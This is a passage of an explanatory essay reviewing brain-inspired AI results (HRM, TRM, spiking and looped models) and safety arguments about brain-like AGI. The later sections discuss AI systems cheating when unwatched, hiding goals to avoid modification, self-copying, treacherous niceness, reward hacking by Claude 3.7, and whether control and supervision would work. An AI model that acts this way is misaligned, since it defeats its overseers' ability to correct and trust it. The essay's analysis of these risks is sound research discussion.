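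(One could reply that the outer loop was brain-inspired as well, since Wang and colleagues say so. But ARC Prize points out that it closely resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier AI design that had both the loop and a learned stopping rule. The brain gave HRM's makers a reason to use the loop, but engineers already had it.)

Two other findings affect how far HRM's scores can be taken as evidence of general intelligence. HRM trains beforehand on each puzzle's worked examples, along with a code that identifies the puzzle. At test time it receives only the code and the new grid, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't trained on. When the team trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 others, it still reached 31%, so most of its score came from training on the test puzzles' own examples.

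The table that stores the codes is also large. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count about 449 million parameters in it, more than sixteen times the 27 million in the network. Calling HRM a 27-million-parameter model is therefore a bit misleading, though it would be unfair to call it a 476-million-parameter model without adding that the program uses only one table entry at a time.

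### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, went further and dropped the biology. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) argues that the biological arguments make it very hard to tell which parts of HRM help and why. It offers a simpler reading of the two states, in which H is the program's current draft of the answer and L is its rough working. Without either one, the program's answer would be harder to improve.

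The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is based on that reading. It uses a single two-layer network both to update the working and to revise the draft. With 7 million parameters, it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, records that it won first prize for papers. Its small size was more remarkable than its score, since Grok 4, a large language model, had already reached 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1. TRM also depends on the puzzle codes as much as HRM does. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy falls to zero if the code is blank or random.

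Unlike the HRM paper, Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on TRM includes a table in which each row gives the share of hard Sudokus the model solves with one thing about it changed.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for working and draft | 82.4% |
| Seven stored states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One stored state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Corrections sent back through the last two steps only, as in HRM | 56.5% |
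| HRM itself, for comparison | 55.0% |

Restoring HRM's method of sending corrections back through only the last steps of its computation lowered accuracy the most, by 31 points. HRM's developers had defended this method partly as more plausible for a brain. Brains may have had to evolve a way to learn without a record of every step, but a computer can keep that record, and doing so improves accuracy on this task.

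The table partly supports HRM. Two states did clearly better than one, so keeping a slowly changing draft separate from rapidly changing intermediate work helps a program solve Sudoku. But the results are evidence against giving each state its own network.

### Later tests of fast and slow processing

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained HRM, TRM and similar programs in one system and compared separate networks with a shared one at the same parameter count. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and a simulation called the Game of Life, and there was almost no difference on arithmetic. Their own model, a single shared network with 13.6 million parameters, reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

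The biggest gains came from ordinary details of training. One experiment changed only which steps the corrections passed through. On arithmetic problems with answers outside the range seen in training, one setting scored 71% and another 18%, even though both covered the same number of steps. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a mechanism borrowed from the brain, or be mistaken for it.

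Glass and colleagues produced the result most favourable to the idea of different speeds. Their program has one network and one state, but each of the 512 numbers stored for each square of the puzzle changes at its own rate:

s ← (1 − a) · s + a · o

Here s is the stored number, o is the network's newest output and a is the rate. If a = 1, the program replaces the old value with the new one. If a = 1/49, the stored number moves only about 2% of the way towards the new value. The rates range between these two values, and the program reads its answer from the slower half.

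The program solved 91.2% of the Sudokus with a full range of averaging rates, 81.9% with a single middling rate, and 55.0% with no averaging. Using a range of rates instead of one therefore added about 9 percentage points. On ARC-AGI-1, the program scored 50.0%, above TRM's published 44.6%.

The reason seems to have little to do with planning. Without averaging, the program solved 99% of its training puzzles but only about half of the new ones, which suggests it was memorising. Averaging guards against this because a slow state can't jump straight to a memorised answer. Glass and colleagues also cite older recurrent networks that used several speeds, so the technique didn't depend on HRM's account of the cortex. Still, someone who borrowed the idea of fast and slow processing from the brain and tried it on Sudoku would have found something useful.

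Excluding memorisation, the evidence that HRM's slow state plans and its fast state executes is weaker. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the two states and finds that they play separable roles. This doesn't establish that one plans and the other executes, because the roles would also be separable if one state held a draft answer and the other held the rough working.

### From Sudoku to language

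A mechanism that helps with Sudoku may not help with other tasks, so Sapient tested its design on text. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with one billion parameters on 40 billion different tokens (words or pieces of words) for about $1,500. The model matched open models two to seven times its size on many tests, and its developers estimate that training it took 96 to 432 times less computation.

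They also changed what the model trained on. Most language models learn to predict every word of ordinary text. HRM-Text trained only on questions with answers, and its training score depended only on the answers. It could also read a whole question at once, where most models read each word knowing only the words before it. The makers added these changes one at a time, at equal computing cost:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) |
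|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicting all the text | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Transformer, scored on answers only | 47.7% | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| The same, reading the whole question at once | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| HRM design with both changes | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |

The brain-inspired design helped on all eight tests in the comparison, but the new training helped more on each one. On school maths, the training added 27 points and the design added 9, which is still a large gain. This is the best evidence so far that HRM's structure is useful outside puzzles.

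*HRM-Text* comes from the company that invented HRM. Its comparison with much more expensive models is also less controlled than the comparison in the table, because some of the training answers came from other AI models, and the $1,500 doesn't include the cost of training those models. The paper also reports that a version with one shared network, like TRM's, became unstable at a billion parameters, though that version also used fewer loops.

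In an independent test, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026, *Towards Looped Models Done Right*) compared a looped language model that had one state with another that had a fast state and a slow one. Both models had 730 million parameters, were trained on the same 336 billion tokens of text and used the same amount of computation. Across ten tests, the two-state model scored more than a point higher on three and more than a point lower on three others. On hard maths problems, it scored 22.0%, compared with 29.2% for the one-state model.

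Huang and colleagues found no benefit, but that does not refute HRM-Text. Their version used the same network for both states, while HRM-Text gives each its own, and they were still evaluating a version with separate networks. They also ran each model only once. But the two studies together suggest that if the design does help with language, the two speeds alone do not explain the benefit.

Looping itself did much better. On school maths, an ordinary model with 28 layers scored 29%. A model of the same size that ran its middle layers eight times scored 62%, close to the 64% of an ordinary model with four times as many parameters. The looped model used about as much computation as the larger one, so it saved memory rather than computation. *Mimir* (2026), which describes a later model built on the HRM-Text design, presents that design as one kind of looped transformer. Brains do reuse the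 same circuits, but looping is too common in ordinary computer programs to count as a distinctively brain-like feature.

### Planning with a map

Wolfgang Maass, a computer scientist in Graz, works on a mechanism further from mainstream AI. A rat in a maze seems to know roughly which way the food is, even if it has never taken the route there. Maass's group asks whether a network could develop the same sense of direction for abstract problems.

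Stoeckl, Yang and Maass, in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, describe a network that learns to predict what it will observe after each action. As it learns, it gives every situation a position s in an imaginary space and every action a a displacement v, so that

s(next) ≈ s(now) + v(a)

When a prediction is wrong, the network adjusts its connections using only the error and the signals at those connections, without passing the error backward through layers. To plan, it finds the direction from its current position to the goal and picks the available action that points closest to that direction.

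Suppose the goal lies 3 units east and 1 north. A step east is (1, 0), so its score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. A step north scores 1 and a step west scores −3, so the network goes east, then repeats the calculation from its new position. It doesn't need to search whole routes or be retrained when the goal changes.

Stoeckl and colleagues report that heading toward the goal in this way works almost as well as the best conventional planning algorithms, which can examine the whole problem before they start. That is a respectable result for such a simple rule, but one would expect it on problems where the direction of the goal is usually a good guide. The rule can mislead in a maze where the only path to the goal starts by leading away from it.

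Maass and Yukun Yang described a newer version, called a generative cognitive map learner, in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps supports goal-directed planning and imagination* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026). It adds randomness so that the network can generate several possible plans. According to Graz University of Technology (2026), the model uses far less energy than deep networks or large language models.

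A better test of the energy claim would compare the planner with another small program that solves the same problems equally well. A specialised planner ought to use less energy than an LLM, for the same reason that a pocket calculator does. The map is still an attractive idea to borrow, because it comes with a definite rule and prediction about where it should fail.

### Sensors, spikes and energy

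The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, has a system called Monty that learns objects by moving a sensor over them and storing what it finds at each location. Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects and compared it with a vision transformer. Monty learned from few views, performed well on objects in new orientations, and could learn new objects without forgetting old ones. It used far less computation than training the transformer did.

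People hope to get those abilities by imitating the brain, and the result deserves to be taken seriously. But Monty's designers built in the assumption that an object is a set of features at locations in space. That assumption works very well for physical objects such as mugs, but it is unclear whether it helps with abstract subjects such as contract law. Hawkins thinks the cortex uses the same kind of map for abstract ideas, but this hasn't been tested with Monty.

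Other groups have built language models whose units send occasional pulses, as neurons do. The largest well-documented example is SpikingBrain, which a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described in 2025. Its smaller version has 7 billion parameters and performs about as well as comparable open transformers. On inputs of 4 million tokens, it took less than a hundredth as long as a standard model to start answering.

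The team converted an existing transformer, Qwen, so most of the model's knowledge came from conventional training. Its speed on long inputs comes mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation and doesn't require pulses. The pulses leave about 69% of the signals at zero, which can save energy on a chip that skips zeros but saves much less on an ordinary graphics processor. The energy saving is useful in a battery-powered device, but it has no obvious bearing on how intelligent the model is.

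### Whether more capable models are more like brains

Another way to look for a link between brains and intelligence is to check whether AI models become more brain-like as they improve, even when nobody is trying to copy the brain. If they did, that would suggest there are few ways to be intelligent and that the brain's is one of them.

Researchers usually measure the likeness by prediction. They show a person and a model the same sentences or pictures, and record the brain's response and the activity a of the model's units. Using some of the items, they fit a weighted sum, ŷ = w · a, that predicts the response at one place in the brain. Then they test the prediction on items they had held back. Brains are noisy, so no model can get a perfect score, and the usual measure allows for this:

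similarity = (correlation between predicted and actual response) / (highest correlation the noise allows)

If the prediction correlates with the response at 0.4 and the noise allows 0.5, the similarity is 0.8.

Early results suggested that AI models become more brain-like as they become more capable. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that neural networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the activity of cells in a monkey's visual cortex. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models and found that those better at predicting the next word tended to predict brain activity better. Richard Antonello and colleagues (2023) tested models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on brain scans of people listening to stories. Predictions of brain activity improved steadily with model size, by about 15% over the whole range.

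In vision, better models have since stopped being reliably better matches to the brain. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) evaluated more than 600 models trained under controlled conditions. As models got bigger, the images they got right and wrong kept getting closer to those people got right and wrong, but their match to activity in the visual system levelled off. Drew Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that the most accurate recent networks were worse than older ones at predicting the activity of cells in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain.

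Language models show some of the same pattern. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tracked models of eight sizes through training. The models' similarity to the brain's language areas grew while they learned grammar, then leveled off as they gained knowledge and reasoning ability. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023) looked at reading times, since people slow down at words they don't expect. Beyond a certain size, better language models were worse at predicting where people slow down, because they had been trained on so much text that they could predict even rare names.

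These results fit a fairly simple pattern, in which a model becomes more like a person while it is learning things people can do, and less like one when it surpasses people or finds another method. The steady rise that Antonello and colleagues found doesn't quite fit, though larger models also give researchers more numbers to base predictions on.

The measure has further weaknesses. Even untrained language models predict brain activity to some extent. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined datasets behind several well-known results. They found that, with one common way of choosing the held-back items, a feature recording only which measurements were close together in time predicted brain activity better than an LLM did. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring measurements are similar whatever the person is hearing.

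### The grid-cell study

Some networks seem to develop brain-like features on their own, which is a more striking likeness. Grid cells are neurons in a region next to the hippocampus. Each one becomes active whenever an animal reaches any of a set of points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 two groups, one at DeepMind, trained networks to track their position from their speed and direction. Units resembling grid cells appeared, and many people took this as a sign that evolution and machine learning had produced the same solution.

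Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) tested how often networks develop grid cells when trained to keep track of their position. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the design and settings. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about a tenth of those had at least one unit that passed as a grid cell.

Whether a network developed grid cells depended heavily on how the researchers encoded its position. The networks that developed them mostly had to report their position through artificial "place cells" whose response had an excited centre, a suppressed surround and a suitable width. Real place cells don't respond this way. With slightly different settings the grids vanished, although the network still did the task. The need to navigate was therefore not enough to produce the grids, which came largely from the researchers' choices.

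Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had earlier developed a mathematical theory of when grid cells should appear, replied that many of the 11,000 networks didn't meet the theory's conditions, so their failure to develop grid cells was no surprise. This is a fair defence of the theory, but they effectively concede the point that matters for brain-like AGI, which is that an engineer can build a network that navigates well without grid cells.

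The study also reports how many attempts failed, a count that is missing from the history of borrowed ideas. Anyone who saw only the networks with grids would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### What small tests can show about AGI

The ideas borrowed from the brain that have held up best reduce the resources a system needs. Looped models use less memory, models that signal in pulses use less energy, and Monty needs fewer training examples. These savings are useful, but they only make existing abilities more efficient, so it would be a mistake to count them as progress towards general intelligence.

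Small tests can also mislead. One shared network did better than two on Sudoku at 5 million parameters, but the same design was unstable on language at a billion. Keeping two states raised the Sudoku score by 15 points but made no consistent difference to Huang and colleagues' language models. If a result can reverse between a puzzle and a modest language model, it is weak evidence about an AI that would have to do a job such as running a shop.

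The failures aren't much evidence against Byrnes either. HRM gets a reward only for stopping when its answer is right. It learns the answers from supplied solutions, and its weights stop changing when training ends. It borrows one idea about timing and leaves out almost everything Byrnes thinks makes the brain's method work. The finding that removing this idea changes little is good evidence about HRM, but almost none about a system that combines planning, rewards and lifelong learning.

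Nobody has built a brain-inspired system at a scale where the comparison would be interesting. A convincing test would start small and repeat the same comparison at several sizes, with equal data and computation and several runs at each size. If the brain-inspired learner's advantage grew with size, even from a poor start, that would be stronger evidence than any single score on a puzzle. Huang and colleagues call for this kind of series for looped models, but say they lack the computing power to extend it to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

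## Why some safety researchers think brain-like AGI would be dangerous

Some safety researchers think it would be a disaster if somebody built a working machine that plans, seeks rewards and keeps learning throughout its life, as people do. Their objection assumes that brain-like AGI is feasible, so it doesn't depend on the gaps in neuroscience or the mixed results of small tests.

### The warning about neuromorphic AI

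The worry began among people who liked whole brain emulation. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, suggested some reasons. Psychologists know a good deal about people, so they could help choose whom to copy. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor later, less humanlike AIs. They would also have far more time to think, so they could rely more on theory and less on brute computing power when designing those AIs.

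Participants in a 2011 workshop, which Salamon and her colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote up, were much less keen. Scientists trying to copy a whole brain will learn how parts of it work long before they finish, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI. It might be very powerful, but it would have neither the known character of a particular person nor a mathematical theory behind it.

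In the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a reader quotes the workshop's best guess that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech", where WBE means whole brain emulation. The tiebreaker was that pushing emulation would probably bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The reader asks whether this is also a reason not to speed up ordinary AI research, and another participant agrees that it is.

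The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this warning in 2014, in his book *Superintelligence* and in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He compared neuromorphic AI to copying a classmate's exam answers, which lets a student skip the understanding usually needed to work them out. Bostrom wanted the builders of the first human-level AI to understand it deeply, and preferably to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it grew more intelligent. He also expected that efforts to emulate the brain would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded.

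*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) plots safety against likeness to the brain as a J-shaped curve. The curve starts with AI designed from scratch. As designs become more brain-like, they also become messier, so people find it harder to give them the values they want, and safety falls. It is lowest for neuromorphic AI, then rises steeply for designs very close to a complete copy of a person's brain, because the copy would include the person's compassion.

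### Choosing between the routes

A foundation that is deciding whether to pay for emulation research could set the problem out like this. Let p be the chance that the research produces a complete emulation before anybody turns the partial results into neuromorphic AI. Assume that without the money, AI designed from scratch will arrive first. The 2011 workshop put the chance of a good outcome in that case at roughly 14%. For illustration, suppose the chance is 50% if emulation arrives first and 5% if neuromorphic AI does. Paying for the research then improves the odds only if

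0.50p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.14

which means that p has to be more than 20%.

The answer depends heavily on the two invented numbers. According to Eth, Bostrom argued that emulation would only postpone the arrival of more powerful AI designed from scratch, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. If that lowers the 50% to 25%, p has to be more than 45%. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also calls the safety case for emulation weak, because emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI. But if neuromorphic AI is no more dangerous than AI designed from scratch, the 5% for neuromorphic AI rises to 14%, and any chance of a complete emulation favours paying.

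The warning therefore depends on neuromorphic AI being unusually dangerous, and Bostrom's reason for thinking so is weaker than it was in 2014, when he could contrast neuromorphic AI with a mathematical design whose makers understood it. Developers can't explain today's leading systems either, so a brain-like AGI would no longer be unusual in being poorly understood.

The warning also depends on neuromorphic AI arriving before emulation. One participant in the *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* discussion doubted that it would, arguing that a working model of a neuron is about as far from an intelligent machine as a transistor is. Someone replied that evolution has already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, and that engineers can look to the brain for one way to arrange them.

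*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, revives the argument in a stronger form. It says that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be "quite bad". For example, a project might use machine learning to fill in whatever it couldn't measure. Training a model to be useful is much easier than training it to be human in every respect that matters, so the result would become more capable without becoming much more like a person.

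The post's author isn't an expert in neuroscience, formed these opinions recently, and thinks AI has taken few ideas from the brain so far. The historical record broadly supports that last point. The author is therefore predicting that AI will take more ideas from the brain as neuroscience improves, which is plausible but hard to check in advance.

### The slot for a reward function

Byrnes has a different worry, which would apply even if the builders of a brain-like AGI understood its learning algorithm perfectly. The programmers could give it any reward function they liked, and the algorithm would work equally well whether the machine was rewarded for designing solar cells, making money or looking after people. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make the machine care whether people live or die.

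Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that a machine with no social instincts would not become kind just by living among kind people. In his example, an observer without such instincts sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. The observer can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds people joining it, but none of this makes the observer want to queue unless the observer already wanted ice cream. Understanding other people's feelings would not make the machine kind either, because hunters and soldiers use the same skill against the animals and people they are about to kill.

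Most people feel some pull towards doing what others do and being liked for it. Byrnes thinks this pull comes from particular innate drives in the Steering Subsystem, the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that supply the brain's rewards. A machine without similar drives would learn what kindness is, and could predict and imitate it when useful, but would have no reason to value it.

A careful upbringing probably wouldn't remove this danger. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes compares programmers to parents, who can often shape a child's behaviour at home. After the child has grown up and lived for years in a distant city, the habits that remain are the ones that suit the adult. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left its training environment, so he expects its reward function and the real world to shape its behaviour much more than its early training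 does.

An indifferent machine becomes dangerous when it also has preferences about the future. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and if nobody switches the machine off. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Programmers could try to build an AGI with no preferences about the future, but Byrnes thinks it would get little done and a less cautious company would soon build a more useful one. He thinks an AGI could instead have a mixture of preferences, as people do, such as wanting to behave honestly as well as get results.

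### Why not just reward good behaviour?

The obvious reward function gives the machine points for good behaviour and takes them away for bad behaviour, but programmers can only penalise what they notice. Suppose honest work scores 1 point and cheating scores 3, but the programmers take away 10 points whenever they catch the machine cheating. If they catch it with probability d, cheating scores 3 − 10d on average, which is more than honest work whenever d is below 0.2. With a penalty of 100 points, cheating still scores higher if d is below 0.02. The penalty gives the machine a reason to learn when people are watching, but not to dislike cheating.

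Irreversible plans pose a further problem. A brain-like AGI would choose plans using a learned estimate of how good they are, like the value function V in temporal-difference learning, and the reward would correct that estimate only afterwards. This is good enough for most mistakes. But if the AGI wrongly expects a good result from rewriting its own reward function or copying itself onto the internet, the correction comes too late.

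When a reinforcement learning system behaves badly, programmers switch it off, change the reward function or the training, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and agrees that it works well today. He expects it to fail once an AI can plan around the programmers, because an AI that foresees being modified if it reveals its goals can hide them. On this view, brain-like AGI would produce better demonstrations and more profit until it became dangerous.

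The claim that knowledge of people doesn't automatically produce concern for them is strong, but the argument's claim about habits is easier to dispute. According to Byrnes, the researcher Matthew Barnett has argued with him about whether an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. Byrnes thinks people believe it will because their own social instincts lead them to cooperate in both, and that a capable agent without those instincts would tell the two kinds of situation apart.

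### Why obedient language models don't reassure Byrnes

LLMs usually follow instructions sensibly, and Byrnes agrees that their apparent niceness isn't generally a front. He attributes it to how they learn. When an LLM trains on text and the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to produce "a". Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because nothing similar happens in a brain. A person who hears a sentence learns to expect such sentences, but has to want to say one before saying it. An LLM that imitates people's sentences also picks up the habits and apparent desires behind them.

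*Foom & Doom 2* uses partly made-up numbers to estimate how much of an LLM's ability comes from imitation. An untrained LLM might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Learning to predict text might raise that chance to 0.1%, training on people's ratings of its answers to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Text prediction supplies 156 of the 164 doublings in that chance, or about 95%.

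That way of counting favours Byrnes's conclusion. Most of those doublings are needed just to produce readable mathematics, and the last few turn a model that almost always fails into a useful one. A short period of reinforcement learning might also change a model's motives much more than its share of the doublings suggests.

Byrnes partly allows for this. He divides a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal if the chance arose, and everything else, such as incoherence and bad temper. Training on people's ratings removes most of the bad temper, but it can't distinguish lasting niceness from the treacherous kind, so their ratio stays the same. He thinks reinforcement learning on hard tasks shifts the ratio towards treachery because it rewards success by whatever means. A brain-like AGI would start with no lasting niceness because it would never have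 imitated people in this way.

He doesn't conclude that people should build AGI from LLMs instead. He doubts that they can, and thinks that if they did, the LLMs would invent brain-like AGI themselves. He also expects that developers could build AGI from LLMs only by relying much more on reinforcement learning and letting the models keep learning, which would remove the reasons today's models are fairly safe.

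### Replies from researchers who focus on LLMs

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control untrustworthy AI at Redwood Research, replied under *Foom & Doom 2* that most of the techniques he thinks about would carry over to brain-like AGI, including training on human feedback, inspecting a model's internals and limiting what an untrusted model can do. He accepts that MuZero and LLMs can differ a lot in safety, but argues that both are products of machine learning and that developers who moved towards something like MuZero would probably use LLMs as a component. He also expects them to have a worse version of the new system to practise on before they have a full AGI.

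Byrnes has answers to each of these. He says training on feedback works for LLMs because it only nudges behaviour that the model already has. In a brain-like AGI, reinforcement learning would have to build all the behaviour, and optimisation that strong finds the flaws in whatever does the scoring. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* points out that researchers inspecting the machine's internals might need careful study to understand one item of its knowledge, and it would have millions. The machine would also keep changing, and a company that paused it for inspection could lose to one that didn't.

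Another common proposal is for weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones. Byrnes imagines a strong AI that has spent six months planning a new company. A supervisor reviewing one of its decisions would lack everything the strong AI learned in those months, so checking even a small sample of decisions could take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

Other readers pointed to recent progress. One noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often exploited flaws in its tasks and that Claude 4 did so much less, which suggests that companies have the incentive and the ability to fix such behaviour. Byrnes replied that he expects ordinary methods to fix cheating that people can see, and that he is worried about an AI that waits for a chance to misbehave. This is a fair distinction, but it makes his view difficult to test, because such an AI could behave as well as a safe one while it waits.

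The most substantial disagreement was over whether good motives would last. Greenblatt argued that an AI with real integrity wouldn't look for loopholes in its principles, and would try to pass them on to any AI it built. He thought developers could test for such integrity if the AI wasn't scheming. Jeremy Gillen, another safety researcher, answered that nobody knows how to give a machine motives that stay intact as it learns, corrects its own biases and discovers new options. Greenblatt's argument starts with an AI that already has integrity, while Byrnes mainly claims that such an AI would be hard to create.

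Byrnes has more hope than Yudkowsky, and he thinks this is partly because of a difference between programmers and evolution. Evolution shaped human desires in two steps, first producing drives, which then shaped the desires. Programmers would write the drives directly, so they would have one less step to get wrong.

### Whether to publish

Working out how the brain produces compassion might make AGI safer, but it might also help someone build AGI sooner. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that participants in earlier discussions of emulation shared this concern but did not reach a consensus.

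In the LessWrong discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate a whole human brain would probably do harm. He also criticises researchers' common excuse that they should publish an idea because it is necessary for safe AGI. If the idea is also necessary for building AGI at all, he argues, somebody would have published it before AGI arrived anyway.

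He separates research on how a brain gets rewards, which he considers dangerous, from research on what it finds rewarding. The first includes how the cortex learns. He puts the circuits that make people sympathetic in the second because a company could build a powerful AGI without them, and so might never study them. He therefore supports mapping the connections in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise about ten a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at the present rate.

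Byrnes's opponent replied that people have often claimed their work would advance capabilities a little and safety a lot, and the results have been bad. Funders can't reliably pick out the exceptions, so they may be right to reject all such work, just as a buyer may be right to leave a used-car lot that probably has one good car. The opponent also suspected that any research harmless enough to publish would be too shallow to help, since it would avoid the question of how an intelligent mind keeps its goals as it changes itself. Byrnes answered that nobody solves that problem for the next generation of humans before handing the world over to them.

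The rule seems sensible, but it depends on the disputed claim that a few simple drives, such as curiosity, are enough to produce intelligence. If Adam Marblestone is right about how much the brain's training signals matter, a map of the Steering Subsystem would show AI developers how to make a machine more capable as well as kinder, and Byrnes could not be fairly comfortable publishing such work.

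Some companies would welcome the help. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes a neuroscientist at the startup Flourish who wants to collect data to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*).

### Proposals to make the likeness an advantage

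Byrnes hopes to copy the part of the brain that makes people care about one another. He guesses that the genome builds compassion and a liking for social norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. In 2025 he proposed two candidates for what those lines do. One makes it pleasant when other people seem happy and unpleasant when they suffer, and the other makes it pleasant to have their approval.

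The main objection is that people have these drives and still commit atrocities. Someone who finds other people's suffering unpleasant can avoid the discomfort by looking away, or by no longer thinking of the victims as people. An AGI with the same drives could have far more power than any human, and might exist in millions of copies. Atrocities don't disprove Byrnes's claim, which is only that humans sometimes have good values. No one can claim even that much for a reward function based on profit. But a drive that works tolerably in a person, who has friends, neighbours and a limited lifespan, might work very differently in a machine.

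In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI who expects AGI to resemble the brain, proposed a way to test AI designs for altruism. Developers would raise many artificial agents in simulated worlds that contained no hint of computers or AI. The agents wouldn't know they were being tested, so they would have no reason to fake kindness, and developers could keep the designs that turned out to be altruistic.

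Cannell also suggested that an AI might aim to increase people's "empowerment", which measures how much their actions can affect their future. In a simple world without chance, empowerment is

E = log₂(number of different futures a person can bring about)

Someone who can reach eight futures has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach two has 1 bit. Developers could build an AI to maximise people's empowerment without writing down everything that people value. But people often want to use up their options, by having a child or giving their savings away, and such an AI might try to stop them. An agent that behaves well in a simulated village without computers might also behave differently when it finds out what it is, and it has to understand the real world before it can do useful work there.

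Conjecture, a London company, proposed "cognitive emulation" in 2023. Such a system would reason the way people do, in steps a person can follow, but it wouldn't copy neurons and might not copy the brain's learning algorithm. Conjecture hoped that the system would have human strengths and make human mistakes, so users would know when to trust it. The goal is appealing, but the proposal describes it in much more detail than how to achieve it. A system limited to human ways of thinking might also lose to rivals without that limit.

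*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, is the broadest of these proposals. It covers detailed models of brains and bodies, AI systems trained partly on brain recordings, and attempts to infer the brain's reward and error signals. Some evidence already supports using brain recordings. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to treat pictures as similar when they produced similar activity in the visual cortex of mice, and the networks became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to a picture.

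The obvious objection is that a machine can see reliably and still have terrible goals. The search for the brain's reward signals is the part of the roadmap most directly related to goals, and Marblestone's point applies there again. People who build the tools have remained interested, and Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) included a talk on connectomics and AI safety by Andrew Payne of the brain-mapping nonprofit E11 Bio.

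### What researchers could test now

All these arguments are about machines that don't exist. The most frightening step, in which an AI hides its aims until it can act on them, is the hardest to test safely. A weak agent might behave well only because it can't yet plan around its programmers. Several of the earlier steps are easier to check.

Researchers could settle the disagreement about habits for small agents with an experiment. They could train the agents with an overseer that catches cheating 95% of the time, make it obvious when the overseer is absent, and see whether the agents stay honest then. Byrnes would expect them to learn to cheat when the overseer is absent. If the agents stayed honest even when they could clearly tell nobody was watching, and continued to do so as they became more capable, that would be real evidence against his view.

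Greenblatt's claim about transfer is also testable. One team could hide a harmful goal in a MuZero-like agent that continues to learn, and another could try to find it with methods developed for LLMs. To test Byrnes's account of LLMs, developers could give copies of one text-trained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and compare how often the copies deceive people on tasks they can all do.

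Neuroscientists could begin testing the social drives in animals. Besides studying the parenting cells in the rodent hypothalamus, they could look for cells that make one animal's distress unpleasant to another. A programmer could then write the rule these cells appear to implement into the reward function of a simulated agent. Researchers could test whether the agent still helped others after it had discovered an easier way to get the same reward, such as never looking at anyone in distress.

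## Forecasts, investment and competition from language models

The time available for such experiments depends on when somebody builds brain-like AGI and whether LLMs reach AGI first. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, from January 2026, Byrnes repeats his forecast that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away. He doesn't take the numbers very seriously, and jokes that he would bet at even odds on "between zero and infinity years".

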